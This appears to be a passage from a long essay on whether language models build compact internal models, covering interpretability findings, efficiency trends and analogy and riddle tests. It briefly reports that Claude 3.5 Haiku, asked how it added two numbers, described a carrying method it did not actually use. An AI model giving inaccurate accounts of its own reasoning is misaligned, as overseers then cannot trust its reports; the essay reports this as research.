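In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers below 100. The models represented each number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit. Editing these variables changed the answers, and the researchers concluded that the models add with a version of the clock method.

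In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied models of similar size and found neurons that each follow a narrow rule. One neuron might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when one of the numbers ends in a certain digit. No single neuron produces the correct sum, but each makes some answers more likely, and together they account for most of the models' accuracy.

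The two findings can both be true. A neuron that responds to every number ending in 6 has activity that repeats every 10 numbers, as it would if it responded to one part of the helix's circle. The helix would then be the compact representation, and the neurons would be the many rules that use it, much as in OthelloGPT. If that is right, models do arithmetic with both a compact representation and a bag of heuristics, and it is more useful to ask how many separate rules use each representation than to ask which of the two a model has.

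Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found elements of both compact models and special rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they studied in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). To add 36 and 59, the model runs two calculations at once. One estimates that the answer is about 92, and the other uses something like a table of last digits to find that it ends in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Each calculation works for many sums, so the model doesn't need a stored answer for every pair of numbers. It doesn't carry digits either, although it described the carrying method taught in schools when the researchers asked how it had got the answer.

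None of these studies shows that language models needed great size or long training to learn the helix. Nikankin and colleagues followed one model through training and found that narrow rules were the main source of its accuracy from early on to the end. They saw no equivalent of the small network's switch from memorised answers to clocks. One possible reason is that language models train on most of their text only a few times, while the small network trained on the same 3,830 pairs for thousands of epochs.

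### Shared parts in an enormous graph

Anthropic's researchers built a more readable approximation of the model out of "features", patterns of activity that usually correspond to a recognisable idea. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the features influenced one another and the output. They could then test the graph by changing features in the original model.

For example, the model answers "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a feature for Texas between the city and the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had merely memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, there would have been no Texas feature to replace.

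Some of the parts also had more than one use. The features that help add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 were active in texts that contain no written sum, such as a reference in which the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used the same core features for the idea of opposites, along with separate features for each language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This is rare evidence that larger models can share more features, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

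The remark about "massive complexity" that Krakauer and colleagues quote against language models comes from the same study. The Anthropic researchers go on to say that faithfully describing the mechanisms apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". They had to prune their graphs heavily to make them readable, and reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their approximation also left part of the model's activity unexplained, and that part still affected the output.

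For a few behaviours, researchers could read out a variable in Claude 3.5 Haiku and change the answer by altering it, so the model meets the first two requirements in those cases. It does not meet the third, because the details the graphs leave out still matter. Each graph also describes only one prompt. To show that the model has a compact method for geography or addition, researchers would need one short description that held for thousands of prompts.

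### Grammar and the double-descent peak

Studies of grammar provide better evidence that a change inside a language model can bring a new ability. Millière and Buckner describe two such studies. Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used models trained only on sentences with the verb next to its subject, yet these models still matched the two correctly when many words came between them. A list of familiar word pairs would not be enough to produce this result.

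In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and recorded when parts of it began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. These links formed within a short period of training, during which the loss fell steeply. Scores on grammar tests rose soon afterwards. When the researchers added a penalty that stopped the links from forming, the model did not gain the same grammatical ability, so the links contributed to that ability. But suppressing them briefly at the start of training improved the finished model, apparently because they compete with other useful structures.

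Krakauer and colleagues call this a candidate for emergence through scaling and compare it to a flock that forms when there are enough birds. The comparison doesn't fit well because Chen and colleagues tracked a model over the course of training, during which its number of parts stayed the same.

The unpublished result by Guth and Ménard is closer to emergence through scaling, because double descent, as Krakauer and colleagues describe it, occurs as a network grows. At the peak of the error, the spectrum of the network's weights, which lists how strongly they vary in each direction from strongest to weakest, changes from exponential to scale-free. In an exponential spectrum, strength falls by a constant factor from each direction to the next. If it halves each time, the eleventh direction has less than a thousandth of the strength of the first, so a few directions account for nearly all the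 variation. In a scale-free spectrum, strength falls as a power of the rank. If it is proportional to 1/rank, the hundredth direction still has a hundredth of the strength of the first.

By this simple count, the reorganised network needs more variables to describe it, although it may use them in a more orderly way and it does perform better. Krakauer and colleagues accept this result but doubt OthelloGPT's board representation. Yet by their own criterion, the board seems to be the stronger case, because researchers can read it, edit it and describe it with 64 variables.

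### Measuring a coarse-graining

Researchers in complexity science have proposed formal tests that would replace such judgements with a calculation. One family of tests, causal abstraction, generalises the carry experiment. Researchers write down a simple model of the network's computation, match its variables to parts of the network, and check that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that the trivial description with only one state also passes this test.

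One can instead use a measure called effective information to test whether the coarse description is better than the detailed one. To calculate it, one sets a system to each of its states equally often and measures how much information its next state gives about the state it was set to. Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three, and from the fourth it never moves. The effective information of this detailed description is 0.81 bits. If one groups the first three states into one, the system has two states and never moves between them, so the effective information rises to 1 bit. The coarse description is more informative because it leaves out only noise.

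Another measure takes the information that a summary variable carries about its own future and subtracts the information that each part carries about that same future. A positive result is sufficient for emergence in this sense. But parts often share information, and if ten of them share one bit, the formula subtracts it ten times, so it tends to miss emergence in large systems. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, devised a correction and showed that it detects emergence in flocks, including a simulated flock of ten birds. A language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can set it to all of its possible states.

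For all of these tests, researchers must also propose the coarse-graining. Liu and Zhang compared two ways of reducing a network of 450 nodes to nine groups. Three measures of how well connected the network is all rose with one grouping and fell with the other. They conclude that emergence is always relative to the chosen coarse-graining and property. If researchers test the wrong summary variables and fail, they learn little about whether better ones exist.

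### Is the complexity in the models or in the tools?

Researchers had analysed networks trained on multiplication modulo 113 with the same mathematical transform that revealed the clocks in addition. They saw activity spread over all the frequencies instead of just five, which suggested a different and much messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the spread came from the transform. With a transform suited to multiplication, the network again uses only a few frequencies.

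The network turns multiplication into addition by using exponents. In the simpler case of arithmetic modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5, the same remainder you get by dividing 12 by 7. The network then adds the exponents with clocks, as before. It had been compact all along, but researchers had looked for different summary variables, just as OthelloGPT recorded "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

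Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the same is true of neural networks in general. In 2023, researchers could make little sense of individual neurons in language models, and one project rated only about 1.7 percent of them as interpretable. With better tools, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and that only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. These figures are preliminary, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He works for Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the claim. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

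Even if Cammarata is right, neurons that are easy to understand don't necessarily form a compact model, since a bag of heuristics could also consist entirely of neurons with one clear job each. One of the essay's examples, a neuron for the *Titanic*, is easy to understand but very specific. Cammarata also trained image networks over a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds. That looks like growth by adding categories, the "more with more" that Krakauer and colleagues contrast with intelligence. But Cammarata also finds that a neuron's extra jobs usually develop from its original one, so the categories are not arbitrary.

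testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, reports another of Goodfire's results: removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in some models raises the loss by only 2.9 percent. Most activity on a given text is therefore dispensable on average. But rare skills such as ten-digit addition barely affect the average, so a rise of 2.9 percent leaves room for the loss of a great many of them. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether such findings apply to their unpublished designs.

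Interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have become less ambitious about explaining networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team once aimed to break networks down into understandable components and describe how they interact, but now gives more weight to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, had announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

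This does not show that language models have no compact structure. Lindsey's main reasons are practical: newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and investigators need to know why models misbehave. Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. One would expect that if the models were bags of heuristics, but also if researchers had been describing them at the wrong level, like someone trying to explain the weather by listing molecular collisions. Anthropic's team is now also studying models at different levels of abstraction, which is closer to searching for summary variables than trying to list every mechanism was.

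One of its newer tools, the natural language autoencoder, comes close to such a search (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One language model describes an activation in ordinary words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the pair to make the rebuilt activation match the original. If a short description were enough to rebuild everything relevant, it would be a coarse-graining of the model's state at that moment. To be part of an effective theory, it would also have to predict what the model does next as well as the full activation does, and the same few terms would have to work across prompts.

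## Do language models achieve more with fewer resources?

Researchers have found some compact structure inside language models but do not yet know how much of the models' ability depends on it. Resource use provides indirect evidence that is easier to collect, because a network that reuses a few general ideas should need fewer resources of some kind than one that learns every case separately. By several measures, language models have become much more efficient since 2023. However, these trends compare older models with newer ones, so they reflect developers' work as well as how the models solve problems.

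### Parameters

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. If a model with 3 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 2.

To find the reference sizes, they trained six small models, the largest with about 800 million parameters, and measured their loss on the answers to test questions. They fitted the results with the formula

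loss = a/N^α + b/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, α and β are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as it trains on more text. Larger, fully trained models then showed which test score goes with each loss. By working backwards from a model's score to a loss, and from the loss to N, Xiao and colleagues could calculate the size of the matching reference model.

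They did this for 29 openly available models and five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density any model had reached doubled about every 3.3 months. The later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 11 in a year. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B, which had come out four months earlier.

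Much of this gain comes from training on more text, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the trend largely to more and better data. The first Llama model, with a density below 0.1, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion. Their calculation assumes that the reference model is trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a developer can raise a model's density by training it on more text than that. Such a model has fewer parameters but uses more data, and more training compute per parameter.

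The benchmarks are another weakness. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some models have trained on material similar to the test questions, and that some developers optimise too heavily for popular benchmarks. The team also makes the MiniCPM models. One of these is among the densest in the study, and the team trained the reference models on text prepared for that model.

### Skills and facts

Greater density may apply to only some kinds of knowledge. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) assembled 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. They range from easy ones, such as what the capital of Portugal is, to harder ones, such as when a little-known university opened or what a computer scientist with a few dozen citations works on.

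Better training might fit a skill such as addition into fewer parameters, because addition follows a short rule. The year a university opened follows no such rule, so a network has to store it. Even if the network has narrowed the year to a 500-year span, storing the exact year takes log₂ 500, or about 9, bits. Earlier experiments suggest that networks store 2 to 4 bits of such information per parameter, so each date takes up the equivalent of two to five parameters.

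Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by roughly 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. If density doubled every 3.5 months for facts as well as skills, a new model would match one ten times its size from about a year earlier. Accuracy at a fixed size would then rise by 1.29 percentage points a month, or about 15 a year. Li compared 100 models with known release dates and found a rise of 0.13 points a month, or less than 2 a year, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

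Benjamin and Lawrence examined an earlier version of the study in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*. They flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the questions about researchers, mostly because several researchers had the same name. They also found that Li's code, contrary to the paper, raised negative scores to zero, which made small models look better. Correcting both problems cut Li's estimate of the size of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. But the trend over time stayed flat in every check they tried. It is also flat in Li's current version, which no longer subtracts points for wrong answers.

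Li concludes that skills compress and facts do not, but the study measures only facts and relies on the Densing Law for skills. Benjamin and Lawrence call that law "very suspect", partly because its reference models were so small, and point out that Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover factual recall. Developers' choice of training text could also explain the flat trend. If developers replace obscure web pages with textbooks and worked problems, a newer model of the same size will gain skills without gaining obscure facts, even if it stores both in the same way.

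If Li is right, a large number of parameters is weaker evidence against intelligence than Krakauer and colleagues suggest. A system that remembers thousands of obscure universities needs parameters to store them, however well it reasons, whereas a mathematician can look such facts up in a library. Compact internal models would also explain why skills can fit into fewer parameters. But better training could just as well raise density by producing a shorter, better-chosen bag of heuristics.

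### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, roughly six per parameter for each token. Researchers call a fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance "algorithmic progress", even when it results from better data.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models. On this scale, capability rose by about 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, and by 0.297 a year at fixed compute. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is very uncertain because the 0.168 is an average over only three families of Llama models. Using the Llama 2 models alone gives a factor of 4, while using the Llama 3.1 models alone gives 20.

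Other estimates vary just as much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three between about 3 and 4 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking the least training compute that any model has needed so far to reach each level of capability.

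A few changes that matter more in larger training runs may account for most of the gains in efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from small networks and measured how much more compute the networks then needed. Together, the improvements they tested had reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. Including published estimates for other improvements brought the total to less than 100.

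They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending both trends to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data cut it by another factor of 3.7, and all the remaining changes by 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,400-fold. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88 percent of that gain, measured logarithmically.

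Epoch AI points out that this extends the trends by about five orders of magnitude, so the exact figures could be far off. But the experiment shows why scale and method are hard to separate, because the same invention helps a developer more if they have a larger budget. It is not evidence of emergence through scaling in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, because the scaling-law exponent differs between two kinds of network instead of changing as one kind grows.

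The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network processes each token. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this design is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every scale. If developers train such models with more compute each year, without inventing anything new, the models' efficiency stays constant relative to an ordinary transformer but grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM.

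Better data may improve efficiency more than better network designs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that paired publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and newer recipes 3.7-fold. The training runs were tiny by current standards, and careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have more capacity for mediocre text.

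The benchmark in this experiment consisted mostly of easy multiple-choice questions in English, which affected what counted as good training data. Training on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, gave much worse results than training on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The experimenters suspect that much of the Pile was of little use for those questions. Some of the measured gain in efficiency could therefore come from training on text closer to the test.

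### Training data

Larger language models learn more from each token. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that larger models needed fewer tokens than smaller ones to reach the same loss.

The formula that Xiao and colleagues fitted shows how a larger network can reach the same loss with less text. Suppose its two terms, one for parameters and one for training tokens, each contribute 0.2 to the loss, and both exponents are 0.3. Making the network ten times as large cuts the first term to about 0.1. The second term can then rise to 0.3 without changing the total, so the network needs only about a quarter as much text. But training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises about 2.6-fold. The reduction in text is also limited, because even with infinitely many parameters, the second term could rise only to 0.4, and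 the network would still need about a tenth of the original text.

Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Once Upon a Time* that a child hears between 100 million and 1 billion words by the age of 13. Developers train large language models on about 10 trillion words, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times as many. Even after a tenfold saving, a model would still need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a child hears.

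Children and language models do not learn the same things, though. A large model learns many languages and a huge number of facts, such as when a university opened, that nobody can know without reading or hearing them. Children also learn from what they see and touch, and from people who respond to them. The numbers therefore exaggerate the difference in how efficiently each learns from language, but these factors probably do not explain the whole difference.

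BabyLM, an annual challenge that began in 2023, tests what models can learn from much less text than usual. Entrants to its Strict track can use up to 100 million words, and entrants to Strict-Small up to 10 million. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the challenge aims to find training methods that need less data and to make models similar enough to people that experiments on them might tell us about human learning. The rules let a model go through its text ten times but, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes, don't limit computation, so entrants can use more compute to make up for having less data.

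*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest overall score in the Strict-Small track on 8 September 2026 was 42.25, an average of nine measures. The top-scoring model came from the researchers' own AI research system, Qiushi Engine, which ran the experiments itself. One of its methods was to rewrite passages more concisely, which left room for other text within the word limit.

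Yang, Zhu and colleagues compared ten leading entries in detail.

| Test | Range of scores | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the grammatical sentence from a pair | 67 to 73% | 50% |
| Judging everyday physical actions | 36 to 41% | 37.5% |
| Tracking where objects are after several moves | 17 to 29% | – |

The models had learned some grammar but very little about the physical world. Their tracking scores may have been poor partly because a model can predict most text without keeping track of anything. If a key moves from a drawer to a box, a model that has often seen "key" near "drawer" may still predict that the key is in the drawer.

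A human learner might not do much better after hearing only 10 million words. Mayer Martins and colleagues estimate that a child hears that many in 2 to 16 months, and few one-year-olds could take these tests. The Strict track allows a fairer comparison with an older child. Even on that track, a small model trained for ten passes over 90 million words scored only 30.3 percent on object tracking.

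Mayer Martins and colleagues then had this small model write stories and a larger model grade them. For a version already trained on 90 million words, a million words of prompts raised its grades as much as another 410 million words of ordinary training would have. These word counts overstate the saving because they leave out the 331,200 stories the small model wrote for practice and the trillions of tokens used to train the grader, Llama 3.1 8B. The small model was also trained specifically to raise these grades. Its object tracking score rose to 33.1 percent, but its scores on most other tests barely changed.

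BabyLM shows that researchers can improve how well models learn from small amounts of text, but it doesn't show that the largest models already learn this way. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data in recent years, and thinks developers have mainly given them broader and better data.

### Price and energy

The price of a given level of performance has fallen even faster than the number of parameters needed to reach it. Xiao and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022. By August 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash performed better and cost $0.075, about 267 times less. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices for equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied between tasks.

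Prices also depend on hardware, on the software that runs the models and on competition. One estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses only open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divides out the falling price of hardware. The remaining improvement is about 3-fold a year.

A lower price per token does not always make an answer cheaper, because many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. If the price per token falls to a tenth but an answer takes 20 times as many tokens, the answer costs twice as much. The cost of a solved problem, such as the cost per puzzle on the ARC-AGI benchmark, is a better measure.

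Energy comparisons with the brain have a similar problem. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates that it performs roughly 30 to 3,000 times as many operations per joule as current AI hardware. The range is wide because nobody knows which events in the brain to count as operations, and published estimates run from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Even an exact figure for operations per joule would not show how much energy either system needs to solve a problem.

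A fairer comparison is the energy used for a whole task. A brain uses 20 watt-hours in an hour. The newest AI chips in Sharma's paper draw about 2 kilowatts each, so one chip uses that much energy in 36 seconds, or in just under 30 seconds including cooling and other overheads. A model that finishes an hour's human work within that time on one chip uses less energy than the worker's brain. On eight chips, it would have to finish in less than 4 seconds, unless the chips were also serving other users. A model could therefore easily use less energy than the brain on a short translation but more on a problem that takes hours of reasoning.

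Training a language model takes far more energy than a child's brain uses to learn. At 20 watts, a child's brain uses about 2.3 megawatt-hours in its first 13 years. A training run that drew 100 megawatts for four weeks would use about 67,000 megawatt-hours, nearly 30,000 times as much. But developers can copy a trained model, unlike a brain, so many people can use the result of one training run. Divided among 100 million users, the energy for that run comes to about 0.7 kilowatt-hours each.

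### Scale, better methods and distillation

Larger training runs, better methods, and small models that learn from large ones all contribute to these trends. None of these by itself amounts to a model doing more with less in the sense Krakauer and colleagues mean, though better methods come closest.

Larger language models need less training data to reach the same loss, but they use more parameters and compute. This is still a change in how a network learns, since the same design learns more from each token when it is larger. One possible reason is that larger networks share more of their features between different cases, as the larger of two Claude models did between languages. Another is that a network with more parts is more likely to find a useful rule early in training. Both explanations fit the same fall in loss.

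Better methods can let a newer model match an older one with less compute and fewer parameters, so in the ordinary sense it does more with less. But these savings come from the work of researchers, which can be expensive. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, studied efforts to speed up the training of a small model called NanoGPT and estimated that each further 1 percent improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour.

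The researchers' work does not count against the model, any more than evolution's role in shaping the brain counts against the brain. The better method matters only if it gives a network ideas that it can reuse. A new network design might do that, but choosing training text that resembles a benchmark could raise the score just as much without giving the network any such ideas.

Distillation means training a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". The teacher can supply finished text or its probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token that came next. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. But DistilBERT could not have been trained without BERT, and training both took 103 percent of the compute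 that BERT took alone.

Distilled models also tend not to be especially compact. Xiao and colleagues compared several small models with the larger ones that developers had distilled or pruned (removing the parts of the network that seem least important) to make them. Only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density than its parent. They suspect developers had not trained the others for long enough. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress because the compute for a distilled model's final training run does not include the compute used for the teacher model.

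Human students depend on teachers too, and Krakauer and colleagues treat fast learning from instruction as a sign of intelligence. To be consistent, they should not count a teacher's help against a language model. They could still object to how much teaching it needs, since DistilBERT took 3 percent of a full training run to learn what BERT could already do. A closer test of their idea would measure the resources a trained model needs to solve an unfamiliar kind of problem.

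## Do language models reuse ideas on unfamiliar problems?

Psychologists test for transfer by changing everything about a problem except the idea that solves it. The new version is meant to be solvable by someone who has the idea, but not by someone who has only memorised the old answer. Researchers have given language models such tests since 2022. Early models passed some and failed others, often because of small changes that hardly affected people. Models released in late 2026 do far better, but it is harder to tell what resources they need to succeed.

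### Letters, digits and stories

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3 with people on four kinds of analogy. One kind used strings of letters. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. In harder versions, the second string ran backwards, repeated each letter or consisted of words such as "cold", "cool" and "warm". Another kind used three-by-three grids of digits that followed a rule, with the last cell blank. The researchers invented these grids for the study, so GPT-3 could not have memorised them.

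GPT-3 beat the average student on both. It did worse than students at deciding which of two stories had the same causes and effects as a third. When the stories had different characters and settings, GPT-3's choices were not reliably better than guesses.

Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the tumour-and-rays puzzle from Gick and Holyoak's experiments. Without any story, GPT-3 suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour. After the story of the general and the fortress, it proposed converging rays and could explain that the general corresponds to the doctor and the army to the rays. When the prompt also contained two unrelated stories, it suggested the injection again, and proposed converging rays only after a hint to consider the stories. Students in those experiments had shown the same pattern.

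This was an informal trial, and the puzzle is so famous that GPT-3's training data probably included discussions of it. GPT-3's failure to solve it without the story is evidence against simple recall. But GPT-3 gave its original answer again once the story was no longer in the prompt, whereas a student might remember the trick for years.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered problems in ways that left them solvable with the same ideas. For the letter-string problems, they supplied an invented alphabet in which up to 20 letters had moved or symbols replaced letters. In an alphabet that begins a u c d e, for example, a u c d changes to a u c e. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75 percent of the simplest problems, GPT-3 solved 49 percent and GPT-4 solved 45 percent. People did about equally well with every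 alphabet, while the models' scores fell sharply on the unfamiliar ones. People solved only 26 percent of the hardest problems, and no model solved more than 20 percent.

For the digit grids, they either moved the blank cell to a random position or replaced the digits with symbols.

| | Original grids | Blank cell moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
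| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

Replacing the digits in the grids with symbols barely hurt the models' performance, but moving the blank from the last position hurt it much more. GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions of a simple grid, so it had probably understood the request. A solver that relied on familiar sequences of digits should have failed on the symbol grids, although the comparison is not exact because those grids left out rules that count up or down. The models seem to have had a rule that worked for any contents, but only when the answer came last. Text usually puts the answer last, and a network that predicts text from left to right gets little practice at filling earlier gaps.

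In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the shuffled alphabets mainly tested counting. To find the letter after *u* in a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to locate *u* in a list, and language models of the time were poor at tracking positions in lists. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code used code to look up positions and then solved the problems about as well as people did. The mistakes were also similar, as 46 percent of GPT-4's and 39 percent of people's followed a different but valid rule.

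This is a good argument that a model can fail an analogy test for reasons other than an inability to reason by analogy. But the comparison is flawed, because Webb and colleagues told the plain version of GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length first. Some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning rather than the counting. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are also several generations old, so we can't infer much from these results about what current models can do.

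### Familiar questions with one detail changed

A similar dispute arose over school mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned word problems from a popular benchmark into templates and changed the names and numbers. Models scored lower when only the numbers changed, although the problems still required the same method. They then added irrelevant remarks, such as a note that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and many models subtracted those five. Such remarks cut some models' accuracy by up to 65 percent.

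Varying the questions is the third of six principles for testing machine cognition in Mitchell's Quanta Magazine interview. The first is to beware of seeing human qualities in anything that speaks fluent English. The others are to doubt one's own hypotheses and run control experiments, to probe inside the system, to distinguish performance from competence, and to study failures and publish negative results. She illustrated the need for controls with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been reading people's faces, which tensed or relaxed as he reached the right number.

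In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday.

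| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

When models got an altered riddle wrong, their answers nearly always assumed a trick that was no longer there. Fascendini and colleagues also checked for memorisation by giving each model the first 40 percent of a riddle and asking it to continue. The more of a riddle a model could reproduce, the more often it solved the original but the less often it solved the altered version. This is strong evidence that a stored answer interfered, much as chess experts overlooked a better move because a familiar one came to mind.

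However, the experiment favoured quick answers, because no model used extended reasoning and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The weakness was common in early 2026 but not universal. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91 percent right overall and usually noticed when the trick was gone, while every other model looked for a trick in more than a third of the altered riddles.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

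All these tests measure whether a model succeeds, but not how much it had to learn first. The AI researcher François Chollet made that the centre of his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In simplified form,

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalisation ÷ (priors + experience)].

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalisation is difficult when a task contains situations that neither priors nor experience have prepared the system for. If two systems with negligible priors reach the same skill at a game, one after 20 sessions and the other after 2,000, the first counts as 100 times as intelligent at that task.

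Chollet's definition is close to what Krakauer and colleagues mean by learning and solving problems "quickly and parsimoniously", but it sets no condition on what happens inside the system. A network that learned quickly by some messy method would meet his definition but not theirs.

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to apply the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. The puzzles require only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that people and machines start with similar prior knowledge. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but combines more rules in each puzzle.

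ARC Prize, which runs the tests, also plots performance against cost per task on its *Leaderboard*, because it holds that intelligence means solving problems efficiently. It defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Very cheap programs can solve some of these puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that learned the puzzles from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that uses no neural network. It searches for the shortest set of instructions that reproduces the example grids, and it solved 13 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each.

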